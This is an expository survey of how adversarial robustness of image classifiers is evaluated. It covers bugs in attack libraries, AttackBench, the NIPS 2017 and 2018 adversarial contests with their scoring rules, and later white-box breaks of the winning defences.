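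When testing a finished model, it hardly matters whether the attack uses the true label or the model's predicted label, as long as inputs the model already misclassified count as errors. The choice matters more in adversarial training, because the network sees the attack's patterns repeatedly and can learn to infer the true label from them, which is called label leaking. Testing with a different attack is a good way to detect this, since a network that has learned FGSM's patterns should benefit little from them against a many-step attack.

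### Attacks that throw away their successes

Even with good settings, an attack may find an adversarial example and fail to return it. Pintor and colleagues found this flaw, which they call F3, in the PGD code of CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. All four returned the attack's last point, even if the model classified it correctly and had misclassified an earlier one.

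Suppose a model misclassifies an image only when one pixel, originally 0.50, is between 0.53 and 0.57, and the loss is highest at 0.55. An attack with steps of 0.04 moves the pixel to 0.54, where it succeeds, then to 0.58, where it fails, then back to 0.54, and so on. The library therefore returns a success after nine steps and a failure after ten.

Pintor and colleagues wrote a check that counts inputs for which the attack found an adversarial example but returned a correctly classified point. The count was zero for an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, where PGD made steady progress. The flaw affected more inputs on models whose loss changes erratically between nearby inputs. PGD discarded an adversarial example it had found for 23 of the 100 images against k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, and for 33 against a defence that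 transforms each image at random. The flaw also affected an attack on MalConv, a Windows malware detector, for 12 of 100 files.

The effect of F3 alone on robust accuracy is uncertain because Pintor and colleagues fixed several faults together. For k-winners-take-all, robust accuracy fell from 67 to 9 per cent after they kept the best point, averaged gradients over many nearby points and ran more steps. Keeping the best point should by itself have lowered the figure to about 44 per cent, since the 23 images were counted as robust only because the attack discarded its successes.

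The same subtraction does not work for the random transformations, because only 32 of the 100 images had counted as robust in the first place. This is probably because a point may fool a randomised model once and not the next time. An attack that keeps any point that ever succeeded could therefore count lucky draws as successes. On such models, the evaluator should retest the chosen point several times.

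The latest release of CleverHans, version 4.0.0, has the flaw. Earlier versions had it too, since the library's TensorFlow 1 code also returns the last point. Early versions of Foolbox stored the smallest successful change found so far, so the rewrite for version 3 seems to have introduced the flaw there. Users of any library can avoid it by wrapping the attack in a function that records the best point, as Pintor and colleagues did.

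They found a related problem in the original AutoAttack, which returns the unaltered image if it finds no adversarial example. This makes no difference in a direct test, but in a transfer attack, an altered image that did not fool the source model might still have fooled the target.

### AttackBench: a test of the attack code

For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of attacks, taken from six libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, Torchattacks, DeepRobust and AdvLib) and from code by the attacks' inventors. They ran the attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, some with defences, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 images from ImageNet.

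AttackBench limited each attack to 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes in total, which allows 1,000 steps if each step needs one of each. The benchmark counts the passes and keeps the best point found, so F3 does not affect its scores. Once an attack reaches the limit, the benchmark returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, which stops the attack's progress without crashing the program.

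For fixed-budget attacks, AttackBench searches for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. In the L-infinity norm it starts at 1/255, doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success, then narrows the range. It tries ten budgets in all, which leaves about 100 steps for each.

To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues first take the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found for each image. These changes give the accuracy curve of an imaginary best attack, which reaches zero at some budget ε₀. An attack's optimality on one model is

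optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ · ε₀ − area under the best curve)

where ρ is the model's clean accuracy and both areas run from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the best curve scores 100 per cent, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ should score zero. The overall score is the average across the models for a dataset.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and the smallest changes any attack found are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. ε₀ is 0.08, and the area under the best curve is the average change, 0.05. Another attack finds changes of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.06 for the first three images and fails on the fourth, and the failure counts as 0.08. The area under its curve is 0.055, so its optimality is (0.08 − 0.055) / (0.08 − 0.05), or 83 per cent.

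One very hard image can inflate this score. If the fourth image needed a change of 0.80 instead, the same attack would score 99 per cent, although it would still fail on that image and do no better on the others. The score also depends on which attacks are in the benchmark, because adding an attack that finds smaller changes lowers the scores of the rest.

No attack scored 100 per cent overall. In the L-infinity norm on CIFAR-10, a version of APGD that tries several target labels came first with 97.6 per cent. σ-zero won for L0 and DDN for L2. Both have inventors among AttackBench's authors, two of whom wrote AdvLib, which also did well. This overlap is a reason to want an independent repetition, though it doesn't make the results wrong, and the code is public.

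### The same attack in different libraries

The detailed results for CIFAR-10 show how much the choice of library matters. The table gives optimality in per cent, and a dash marks a combination without a reported result:

| Library | FGSM, adversarially trained network | PGD, undefended network | PGD, adversarially trained network | Carlini-Wagner (L2), adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
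| AdvLib | – | 96.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
| Foolbox | 60.3 | 95.4 | 94.6 | 94.4 |
| Torchattacks | 60.3 | 88.6 | 97.8 | 84.4 |
| DeepRobust | 60.3 | 86.0 | 97.9 | – |
| ART | 60.3 | 77.4 | 96.8 | 68.8 |
| CleverHans | 60.3 | – | – | 95.5 |

FGSM has so few settings that all five versions get the same score. For PGD, the ranking of the libraries depends on the network. ART's version is almost 20 points behind AdvLib's on the undefended network but slightly ahead on the adversarially trained one. Cinà and colleagues ran each library with its default settings and do not explain this difference. The cause could be a step size that does not shrink with the budget, because an undefended network fails after tiny changes.

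ART's Carlini-Wagner attack does worse partly because it uses its passes inefficiently. It computes the gradients of two logits separately, so it made 1,523 backward passes per image but only 476 forward passes, compared with 1,000 of each for CleverHans. Cinà and colleagues had cut the attack's steps to fit the cap, so its scores do not measure how well it performs with its usual number of steps.

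The largest gap that Cinà and colleagues discuss is for APGD in the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, where the original code scores 90.9 per cent and ART's version about 26. They trace it to ART's default of five restarts, compared with one in the original. At 100 steps per restart and two passes per step, five restarts can use 1,000 passes at a single budget, so the search may reach the cap on passes after trying only two budgets. Without the cap, the extra restarts would give the attack more chances to succeed at each budget.

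The restarts may not fully explain the difference. ART's version also used fewer passes on average than the original, about 1,180 against 1,530. In the L2 norm, with the same restarts, it scored only two points below the original on the undefended network. The comparison may also be partly between two algorithms, because the 90.9 per cent belongs to a variant of APGD designed for the L1 norm, while Cinà and colleagues list ART's version as plain APGD. L1 needs special treatment because the simplest L1 step changes only one pixel, which is why CleverHans does not allow PGD in that norm.

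A library's version of an attack sometimes scores higher than the original code. On ImageNet, the original APGD scores 39.1 per cent in the L-infinity norm and 36.2 in L2, while AdvLib's version scores 97.0 and 95.9. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original uses cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib uses DLR. But on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the two versions score within half a point in the L-infinity norm, so the loss alone may not explain the ImageNet results.

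### Bugs and unsuitable defaults

A user can change the number of restarts or the loss, but a coding error needs a repair. Cinà and colleagues describe three errors that crash the program:

- The original code for the Brendel-Bethge attack, which follows the decision boundary using gradients, crashes unless the model misclassifies every starting point.
- DeepFool in Torchattacks crashes on a batch that contains a label equal to the number of classes.
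- The L0 version of FMN, a minimum-norm attack, crashes in Foolbox when it tries to bring a change back within its limit.

The results for APGD in Torchattacks point to a fault more dangerous than a crash, because nothing alerts the user. On batches of many images, the attack made one forward pass per image, computed no gradients and had a success rate of 5.2 per cent on the undefended network. Its successes were apparently the images the network already misclassified. On batches of one image, it was among the best attacks. Cinà and colleagues do not explain the difference, which could come from the library or from the way it interacts with their wrapper. An evaluator who trusted the large-batch result would have reported a robust accuracy of about 95 per cent for a network with no defence.

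This attack changes nothing, so its optimality should be zero, but Cinà and colleagues list it as 66 per cent. Scores for other implementations with low success rates may therefore also be too high, including those for Carlini-Wagner in ART and Torchattacks, which succeeded on only 61 and 73 per cent of the images.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise these results and warn that a robustness certificate may be invalid if it rests on a weak attack. They present no new experiments. They attribute APGD's 90.9 per cent to AdvLib's version instead of the original code, but the detailed results in the earlier paper give AdvLib's version an average of about 81 per cent. In the AAAI 2025 version, they advise researchers to test new defences with attacks other than the usual ones.

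Running the same attack in two libraries is an easy way to find a faulty implementation. *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for SecML-Torch, the newer Cagliari library, runs PGD with the library's own code, Foolbox's and AdvLib's, and gives cross-checking as one reason for using all three. Its sample settings are a budget of 0.1, five steps of 0.02 and no random start. The steps only just add up to the budget, so all three versions could give the same result and still miss adversarial examples that a longer run would find.

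## Running a competition: the NIPS 2017 attack and defence contest

Even when the attack code has been checked, someone must choose which attacks to test a defence against. If the defence's inventor chooses weak attacks, the defence will look stronger than it is. In Google Brain's contest at NIPS 2017, rival teams chose the attacks. The contest was one of five competitions that the conference accepted that year, according to NIPS's *Competition track* (2017).

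### Why a contest and not an author's own tests

Researchers normally test a classifier on data from the same source as its training data, and its loss on that data is a fair estimate of how it will do later. But an attacker can send inputs from any source. Kurakin and colleagues therefore argue that testing a defence against attacks its author prepared in advance is not enough, because a new attack may work in a way the author did not foresee. They say a proof of robustness would be better, but deep networks are hard to analyse, so they present a contest as a compromise. It is less conclusive than a proof, but it tests defences against independent attackers who want to win.

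Researchers who propose a new attack have the same problem in reverse. If the attack beats a defence they re-implemented themselves, the attack may be strong or their copy may be poor. In the contest, each defence team supplied its own program, so nobody had to rely on a copy.

The contest made the attackers independent, but it gave them little reason to study any particular defence. An attack's score was its average over about a hundred defences, so completely defeating one added at most one percentage point. The sensible strategy was to look for images that fool most networks.

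### From submission to adversarial image

The organisers opened the contest in July 2017, held three optional development rounds in August and September, and accepted final entries until 1 October. The contest had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs, which the organisers ran. According to *pytorch nips2017 adversarial*, a code archive by two participants, they built their entries around a development toolkit in the CleverHans repository. The toolkit included sample attacks, sample defences and a tool for scoring attacks and defences against each other.

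Kurakin and his co-organisers collected new photographs that fit ImageNet's labels, so that teams could reuse existing classifiers but could not have tuned their entries to the test images. They labelled the photographs with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave teams 1,000 images for development and kept another 5,000 secret until the final round.

This way of labelling probably favoured easy images. The winning defence classified 95.3 per cent of the attacked contest images correctly, while an undefended Inception v3 classified only 76.7 per cent of clean ImageNet photographs correctly in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017). Contest scores can therefore be compared with one another but not with accuracies on the usual ImageNet test images.

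The evaluation had five steps:

1. The organisers' program split the images into batches of 100 and drew an L-infinity budget for each batch at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255.
2. It ran every attack on every batch. The attack received the images, the budget and, in the targeted track, the labels to aim for.
3. It projected each altered image back into the budget.
4. It ran every defence on all the projected images.
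5. It compared the defences' answers with the true or target labels and added up the points.

The projection enforced the budget without disqualifying anyone. Exceeding the budget gave an attack no advantage, and the attack might lose its effect when the program trimmed the change.

Each program had 500 seconds per batch, or five seconds per image. This limit constrained attackers. The three best untargeted attacks took a median of 423, 421 and 497 seconds. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, chose in advance which networks to attack at each step, because an undefended network was usually fooled after three or four steps and attacking it further wasted time. The team iwiwi, which came fourth among the untargeted attacks, needed only 76 seconds. It had trained a network beforehand to turn a clean image directly into an adversarial one, with the gradient from a public defence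 as an extra input.

Attack programs could not query the defences, because every program ran in an isolated container and the attacks produced their images before the defences classified them. All the attacks were therefore transfer attacks, although teams could learn a little from their scores in the development rounds and revise their entries.

### Scoring

Let D be the set of defences that count, A the set of attacks that count, and N the number of images. Image xₖ has the true label yₖ and, for targeted attacks, the target label tₖ. The scores are

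untargeted attack a: (1 / (|D| · N)) × the number of pairs (d, k) for which d(a(xₖ)) ≠ yₖ

targeted attack a: (1 / (|D| · N)) × the number of pairs (d, k) for which d(a(xₖ, tₖ)) = tₖ

defence d: (1 / (|A| · N)) × the number of pairs (a, k) for which d(a(xₖ)) = yₖ

In the last formula, A includes targeted attacks, which also receive their target labels. A program that ran out of time got no points for the images it missed. It also did not count towards the other side's scores, so no defence could gain points from an attack that crashed.

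The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences, but not all of them counted towards the scores. The published results give each entry's points and its score, which is the points divided by the maximum possible. The winning defence had 691,044 points and a score of 0.953164, so the maximum was 725,000. At 5,000 images per attack, that means 145 of the 156 attacks counted. The winning untargeted attack had 410,363 points and a score of 0.781644, which gives a maximum of 525,000, or 105 of the 107 defences. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), whose defence came second, write in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* that it faced 156 attacks, but that is the number entered.

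The formula for defences makes results look better than a normal robust accuracy for two reasons. It includes targeted attacks, which made up about two-fifths of the attacks entered and transfer between networks much less well than untargeted ones. It also combines results from four perturbation budgets with an average of 10 out of 255, so it does not give the accuracy at any one budget.

### Average against worst case

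After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated worst-case scores. For a defence, this is its accuracy against whichever attack hurt it most:

worst case of d = the minimum over a in A of (1/N) × the number of images k for which d(a(xₖ)) = yₖ

The organisers published both scores for the five best defences by average, the best baseline and the defence with the highest worst-case score:

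| Defence | Rank by average | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| erko | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

When the defences are ranked by worst-case score instead of average, Moraes's entry moves from 24th to first, and the top four by average appear behind it in reverse order. TSAIL's winning defence classified only 592 of the 5,000 images correctly against its most damaging attack, but this lowered its average by only 0.6 percentage points because that attack was one of 145. Its average over the other 144 was 95.9 per cent.

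An average over attacks also depends on which attacks entrants submit. Suppose defence A classifies 96 per cent of images correctly under any weak attack but 10 per cent under any strong one, while defence B gets 80 per cent under both. A averages 87.4 per cent against nine weak attacks and one strong one, which beats B, but 53 per cent against five of each, which loses to B. The worst-case scores are the same in both contests, at 10 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B.

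The worst case is the better measure for security, since an attacker who finds one method that works has no reason to use the others. Its drawback is that a single attack can determine a defence's score, and a defence keeps a high score if nobody enters a strong attack on it. Moraes's 53.6 per cent is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy for the contest's images and budgets. The figures also don't show who would have won under a worst-case rule, because the teams built their entries for the average.

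In the attack track, three ways of scoring the same entries produced three different winners. Ranked by average performance, TSAIL beat Huang by 2,514 points out of 525,000, about half of the points available against one defence. When Kurakin and colleagues scored each attack by its success against the defence that resisted it best, Huang's attack scored highest, at 34.1 per cent, and TSAIL's reached only 13.6 per cent. A third party then published a ranking modelled on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, in which a link from an important page counts for more. This ranking put iwiwi first, which the team took as a sign that its attack was especially good against strong defences.

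The contest's worst-case score is still lenient, because it chooses one attack for the whole set of images. A real attacker can try several attacks on each image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend counting an image as correct only if the defence survives every attack on it. A made-up case with two attacks and four images shows the difference:

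| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misclassified | Correct | No |
| 2 | Misclassified | Correct | No |
| 3 | Correct | Misclassified | No |
| 4 | Correct | Correct | Yes |
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 25% |

The contest's average score would be 62.5 per cent and its worst-case score 50 per cent, but an attacker who can use both methods would reduce the defence's score to 25 per cent. The organisers could have calculated this stricter score without new experiments, since they had run every defence against every attack on the same images.

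### The winning denoiser

TSAIL, the Tsinghua University team that won both attack tracks with MI-FGSM, also won the defence track. Its defence, which Liao and colleagues describe, puts a denoising network in front of the classifier. The denoiser predicts the adversarial noise in an attacked image x* and subtracts this prediction to get a cleaned image x̂.

Liao and colleagues first trained their denoiser to minimise the pixel difference between x̂ and the clean image x, but this did not protect the classifier. On images attacked with a budget of 16, the denoiser removed more than 60 per cent of the noise, yet the classifier's accuracy was 13.8 per cent, slightly worse than the 14.4 per cent without any defence. The remaining noise was small in the pixels but grew from layer to layer, until the network's last layers responded almost as they did to the original attack.

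They therefore trained the denoiser to minimise

‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁

where f gives the activations in one of the classifier's last layers. The denoiser now has to restore what the classifier computes, whatever happens to the pixels. In the version that the team later used in the contest, f is the last convolutional layer, and accuracy on the same attacked images rose to 67.4 per cent. The cleaned images from a closely related version, which uses the logits, contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. This kind of denoiser partly works by adding a perturbation of its own that pushes the classifier back towards the right answer.

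For the contest, the team trained its denoisers on 14 kinds of attack, all with a perturbation budget of 16 and most of them iterative attacks on several networks at once. It defended four networks, each with its own denoiser, and averaged their logits. Many of the rival attacks were also iterative attacks on ensembles of public networks, so the training images were probably much like those in the final test. That would help explain the large gap between the average and the worst case, since an unfamiliar kind of attack could still fool the defence.

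### The randomised runner-up

Xie and colleagues, who entered as iyswim, changed each image at random before classifying it. Their defence resizes a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at a random position in a black 331 by 331 frame. An image r pixels wide can go in (331 − r + 1)² positions. Summing over r from 299 to 330 gives 12,528 combinations of size and position, and an attacker cannot know which one the defence will use.

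In tests that Xie and colleagues ran with CleverHans, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended Inception v3 to zero. With the random layers added in front, the network classified 96.9 per cent of the same attacked images correctly. They attribute this to the overfitting that also makes iterative attacks transfer poorly. Another likely reason is that Carlini-Wagner is a minimum-norm attack, so its examples may lie just across the decision boundary, and a slight resizing can push them back.

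Randomisation helped much less against one-step attacks. Under FGSM with a budget of 10, it raised Inception v3's accuracy from 33.0 to 52.4 per cent. The team therefore put its random layers in front of a network that Tramèr and colleagues had trained to resist such attacks. This combination reached 94.3 per cent in the same test.

The contest entry was less random than the version used in most of the experiments. It used sizes from 310 to 330, which allow 3,794 patterns, and flipped the image half the time. It also averaged the network's predictions over 30 random patterns for each image, which made the output more accurate but also more predictable.

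Other simple additions did nearly as well. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who entered as erko, came fourth. He smoothed each image with a median filter, which replaces each pixel's value with the median of the values in a small window around it, and averaged the outputs of several adversarially trained networks. His worst-case score was higher than those of the three teams ranked above him.

### The published baselines

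Xie and colleagues added their random layers to a public network that influenced both attacks and defences in the contest. Tramèr and colleagues, who included Kurakin and Goodfellow, had trained this network, an Inception-ResNet v2, on adversarial examples made with other networks. It won the first development round. They then released it, and most of the top defences in the final round built on it. On its own, the network ranked 56th in that round, with an average of 77.3 per cent. The random layers raised that average by 15 points without further training.

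Releasing the network's parameters also helped attackers. TSAIL, Huang and iwiwi all included the network among those they attacked, so their entries were white-box attacks against the baseline. This probably explains why the baseline, which had looked like the best defence in August, was almost useless against at least one attack in October, with a worst-case score of 1.9 per cent.

In the targeted track, TSAIL's team found that its targeted examples did not transfer to other networks, so it attacked several widely used ones. Its entry still hit the target label 40.2 per cent of the time on average, most likely because many defences contained one of those public networks with little added protection. Consistent with this, every targeted attack had a worst-case score of zero, meaning that each met at least one defence on which it never hit the target.

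Attackers could not see the complete defence, but they could often guess its main component and attack that directly, so the contest was less of a test against unknown models than one would expect from its rules. The baseline attacks served mainly as a low standard for entrants to beat. FGSM scored 34.6 per cent and ranked 44th of 91, while the winner scored 78.2 per cent.

### White-box attacks on the winners

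Within months, three papers tested the two leading defences against attackers who knew how they worked:

| Defence | Attack by | Budget (out of 255) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | Uesato and colleagues | 2 | 0% |
| Denoiser | Athalye and Carlini | 4 | 0% |
| Randomisation | Uesato and colleagues | 2 | 1% |
| Randomisation | Athalye and colleagues | 8 | 0% |

Breaking the denoiser required no new attack method. It is an ordinary network with usable gradients, so an attacker can treat the denoiser and the classifier as one longer network and run PGD on the whole. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, did this with the code and trained model that Liao and colleagues had released. PGD produced their chosen target label every time. Athalye and Carlini describe their perturbation budget of 4 as stricter than the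 original paper's, but Liao and colleagues had tested at 4 as well as 16.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reproduced the original test before breaking the defence in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The defended model kept 75 per cent accuracy against adversarial examples built on the classifier alone. When they ran PGD through the denoiser too, accuracy fell to zero at the same perturbation budget. They note that Gu and Rigazio had found a similar weakness in 2014 in a denoiser for handwritten digits. It stopped attackers who did not know about it but made the complete system easier to attack for those who did.

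Liao and colleagues had reported good results against "white-box" attacks, but these attacks targeted the classifier without its denoiser. They acknowledge in a footnote that Carlini and Wagner would call such attacks oblivious, because the attacker does not know the defence exists. Readers who miss the footnote could easily misunderstand the abstract's claim of white-box robustness.

The randomised defence took slightly more work. Xie and colleagues had tested it against an attacker who tries to fool 21 fixed patterns at once, and the strongest such attack left Inception v3 with an accuracy of 32.8 per cent. They dismissed an attack on all 12,528 patterns as "computationally impossible". It is not, because the attacker can maximise the average loss over random patterns t:

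∇ₓ E[L(t(x), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(t(x), y)]

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so a small random sample of patterns gives a usable estimate of it. At each step the attacker draws a few new patterns, averages their gradients and moves the image. Over many steps the image becomes adversarial for nearly all patterns, including ones the attacker never drew. Athalye and colleagues call this Expectation over Transformation. Accuracy fell to zero even though they counted an attack as successful only if the defence gave a wrong answer ten times out of ten.

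Huang had used almost the same idea in the contest, averaging gradients over small random rotations, stretches and other distortions to make his examples transfer better. But he could not aim it at a particular defence, and no attack in the contest pushed Xie and colleagues' entry below 25.2 per cent.

None of the three papers attacked the exact contest entries. Uesato and colleagues tested each idea without extra adversarial training, Athalye and colleagues put the random layers in front of an ordinary Inception v3, and Athalye and Carlini do not mention the four-network ensemble. The complete entries might have kept a little more accuracy, but there is little reason to expect it. An attacker can compute gradients through an ensemble in the same way, an average over 30 patterns is close to the average that the attack maximises, and the contest had shown that the adversarially trained baseline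 was weak against attackers who had its parameters.

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) later replaced the separate filter with denoising steps inside the network, and trained the whole network adversarially. It reports that denoising consistently improved robustness to white-box PGD attacks of up to 2,000 steps.

### Does it matter that the contest tested only transfer attacks?

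Supporters of the contest can reply that white-box attacks don't refute its findings, because the rules gave attackers no access to the defences. Kurakin and colleagues conclude only that practical systems may reach reasonable robustness in the black-box case, and they warn that denoising fails against an attacker who knows about it. Liao and colleagues argue that black-box defences are more useful because attackers rarely have white-box access to real systems. Uesato and colleagues, who broke both defences, still credit them with real progress against black-box attacks.

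Athalye and Carlini reject this argument. They write that Carlini and Wagner defined the oblivious attacker as an extremely weak opponent to show that some defences fail even against it. They argue that a serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present, and that a black-box attacker may know which defence is used and lack only its exact parameters. In their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail against black-box ones. They give no transfer results for the denoiser, so they expect this of it but have not shown it.

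The contest's own figures are better evidence. TSAIL's defence fell to 11.8 per cent against a transfer attack from a team that could not query it and did not have its parameters. That result shows, even without the white-box papers, that an outsider could defeat the defence. The average of 95.3 per cent shows that most attacks then in use, aimed at networks in general, failed against it. The defence is therefore useful against an attacker who picks a standard method and never learns whether it worked, but not against one who can try several methods and see the results.

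The reply is therefore fair to the contest, but the winning score does not measure robustness. The rules prevented a determined attempt to break one particular defence, which is what makes a rival's test more demanding than an author's. Kurakin co-wrote *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), the proposal for the next year's contest. It describes the 2017 event as having pitted models against attacks "only indirectly", and its rules let attackers observe a model's decisions.

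## Keeping a running comparison: later contests, leaderboards and fixed attack suites

The NIPS 2017 contest ranked only what teams had submitted by 1 October 2017, so anyone who invented a defence a month later could not find out where it would have placed. *RobustBench* points out that a contest with a deadline can identify only the best defences at that time. Later organisers tried to fix this, and some also dropped the rule that kept attackers from querying the defences.

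The first successor to the NIPS 2017 competition was the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD), which the organisers of GeekPwn, a hacking contest in Shanghai, ran in 2018 under nearly the same rules. Because entrants in 2017 had to publish their code, CAAD teams could start from the previous year's winning programs. Attackers still had to rely on transfer, so they could not aim an attack at one particular defence. The best team won 38,000 US dollars, according to GeekPwn (2018).

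### A thousand queries per image

The Adversarial Vision Challenge was held a year later at the same conference, by then renamed NeurIPS. Its organisers included Papernot from CleverHans, Kurakin from the 2017 contest and Foolbox's three authors. Their proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, argues that defending against generic transfer attacks is much simpler than defending against attacks made for a specific model. The three Foolbox authors had also run a continuous benchmark since August 2017 that gave attacks access to a model's scores and gradients. They considered this setup useful for research but unrealistic as a test of security.

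The new contest gave attacks an intermediate level of access to the model. For each image, an attack could submit up to 1,000 inputs of its choice and received only the label for each. The organisers withheld scores and gradients partly because a defence can easily mask both. They also required every model to always give the same answer to the same input, which would have excluded the randomised runner-up of 2017.

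Instead of setting an epsilon, they scored the size of the smallest successful change in the L2 norm. With M₅ and A₅ for the five best models and attacks, the scores were

model m: the median over images of (the smallest change that any attack in A₅ found against m)

attack a: the median over images and over models in M₅ of the change that a found

A good model has a high score and a good attack a low one. If an attack found nothing, the organisers recorded the distance to a plain grey image. A made-up case with two attacks and three images shows how the model score works:

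| Image | Change found by attack 1 | Change found by attack 2 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Median | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The model scores 1.1, which is lower than its median against either attack alone. This rule was stricter than the one used in 2017, when the organisers calculated worst-case scores with one attack for the whole set of images. It also gave attackers a reason to study the hardest defences, since a success against a weak model outside the top five did not count.

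The rule is circular, because the organisers needed the best attacks to find the best models and the best models to find the best attacks. Testing 100 attacks on 100 models, with 200 images and 1,000 queries per image, would have required two billion queries, or about 925 days on one graphics processor at the permitted 40 milliseconds per query. The organisers instead ran elimination rounds, starting with 10 images and dropping the worse half each time, which cut the maximum to 82 days. On the contest's web page, AIcrowd's *nips 2018 adversarial vision challenge untargeted attack track*, they promised a new top five every two weeks, but they held two such rounds before the final one.

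### What won in 2018

The final report, also called *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, lists 352 participants in the defence track, 96 in the untargeted attack track and 63 in the targeted one. All three winning defences relied on adversarial training, whereas the two best defences of 2017 had put a denoiser or random resizing in front of a network. The new rules probably contributed to this change, but researchers had also broken both of the 2017 defences by then.

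The winning defence came from the team Petuum-CMU. Its method, TRADES, trains a network f to minimise

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is large if some allowed change moves the network's output far from its output on the clean image, whether or not that output was right. A smaller λ gives more weight to stability and less to accuracy on clean images.

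*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy example to explain why robustness and accuracy can conflict. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the true label flips from one stretch of length ε to the next. A classifier that follows the labels makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but an attacker who can move an input by ε can always push it into a neighbouring stretch, so the classifier's robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack. Real images are unlikely to follow such an extreme pattern, but the example shows that the most accurate classifier need not be the most robust.

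Zhang and colleagues report that their entry beat the runner-up by 11.41 per cent in mean L2 distance, among about 2,000 submissions. The contest, however, used the median. A few images on which an attack does badly can raise the mean a lot without changing the median, so the official margin may have been larger or smaller.

The attackers mostly used their queries to improve transfer attacks. Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, who won the untargeted track, computed two directions on each of 11 surrogate networks. For each direction, they queried the target to find how far the image had to move before the label changed. They kept the shortest successful change and refined it with the Boundary Attack. They found that directions from adversarially trained surrogates transferred better.

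Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong, who came second in the same track, reduced the random search from the image's 12,288 numbers to 300 by drawing noise on a 10 by 10 grid and enlarging it to cover the middle of the picture. Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, who came second in the targeted track, had noticed that the denoisers and random transformations of 2017 both filter out fine detail, so they searched with smooth noise, which such filters would leave in place.

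After the contest, the organisers tested the three winning defences against four gradient-based attacks with full access to the models. The winners' advantage over the baselines carried over only "to a small extent". Limiting attackers to 1,000 queries that return only labels is a real obstacle to them, and a defence can exploit it without being robust to white-box attacks. However, the winning attacks came much closer to the white-box results than the baseline attacks had.

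### One network, open to any attack

Mądry and colleagues wrote in 2017 that secure neural networks were "within reach". To test the claim, they invited everyone to try to break a single defence, with one challenge for MNIST and another for CIFAR-10.

They published the training code, the architecture and two trained networks, but kept the target's parameters secret. They also published a digital fingerprint of the secret file so anyone could later check that they had not swapped it. Entrants could change each pixel by up to 0.3 for MNIST and 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10, the same limits as in the group's paper. An entrant altered all 10,000 test images within the limit and emailed them to the group, which replied with the network's answers. Repeated entries were technically a very slow query attack, but the group treated them as transfer attacks on the leaderboard.

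According to the project's page, *mnist challenge* (2017), the best transfer attack at the start reduced the network's accuracy to 96.08 per cent. Within about a week, Florian Tramèr lowered it to 93.54 per cent by running PGD against three adversarially trained copies of the network. The best entry, in September, lowered it to 92.76 per cent using a network trained to generate adversarial examples.

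The group released the parameters in October 2017 and opened a white-box leaderboard the next month. Its own first entry, PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts, reduced the model's accuracy to 89.62 per cent. Other people's attacks lowered this to 88.85 per cent by May 2018, 88.42 per cent by February 2019 and 88.00 per cent by August 2021. In almost four years, these attacks found adversarial examples for only 162 more of the 10,000 images, most of them by February 2019. The group stopped taking entries in May 2022. Such slow progress is much better evidence that the true figure is near 88 per cent than any author's own test, though it is not proof.

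The CIFAR-10 network was less robust to begin with. *cifar10 challenge* (2017) lists its accuracy as 47.04 per cent under the group's best white-box attack in December 2017 and 44.71 per cent under the best attack by August 2018. Giving PGD ten restarts was enough to lower accuracy to 45.21 per cent.

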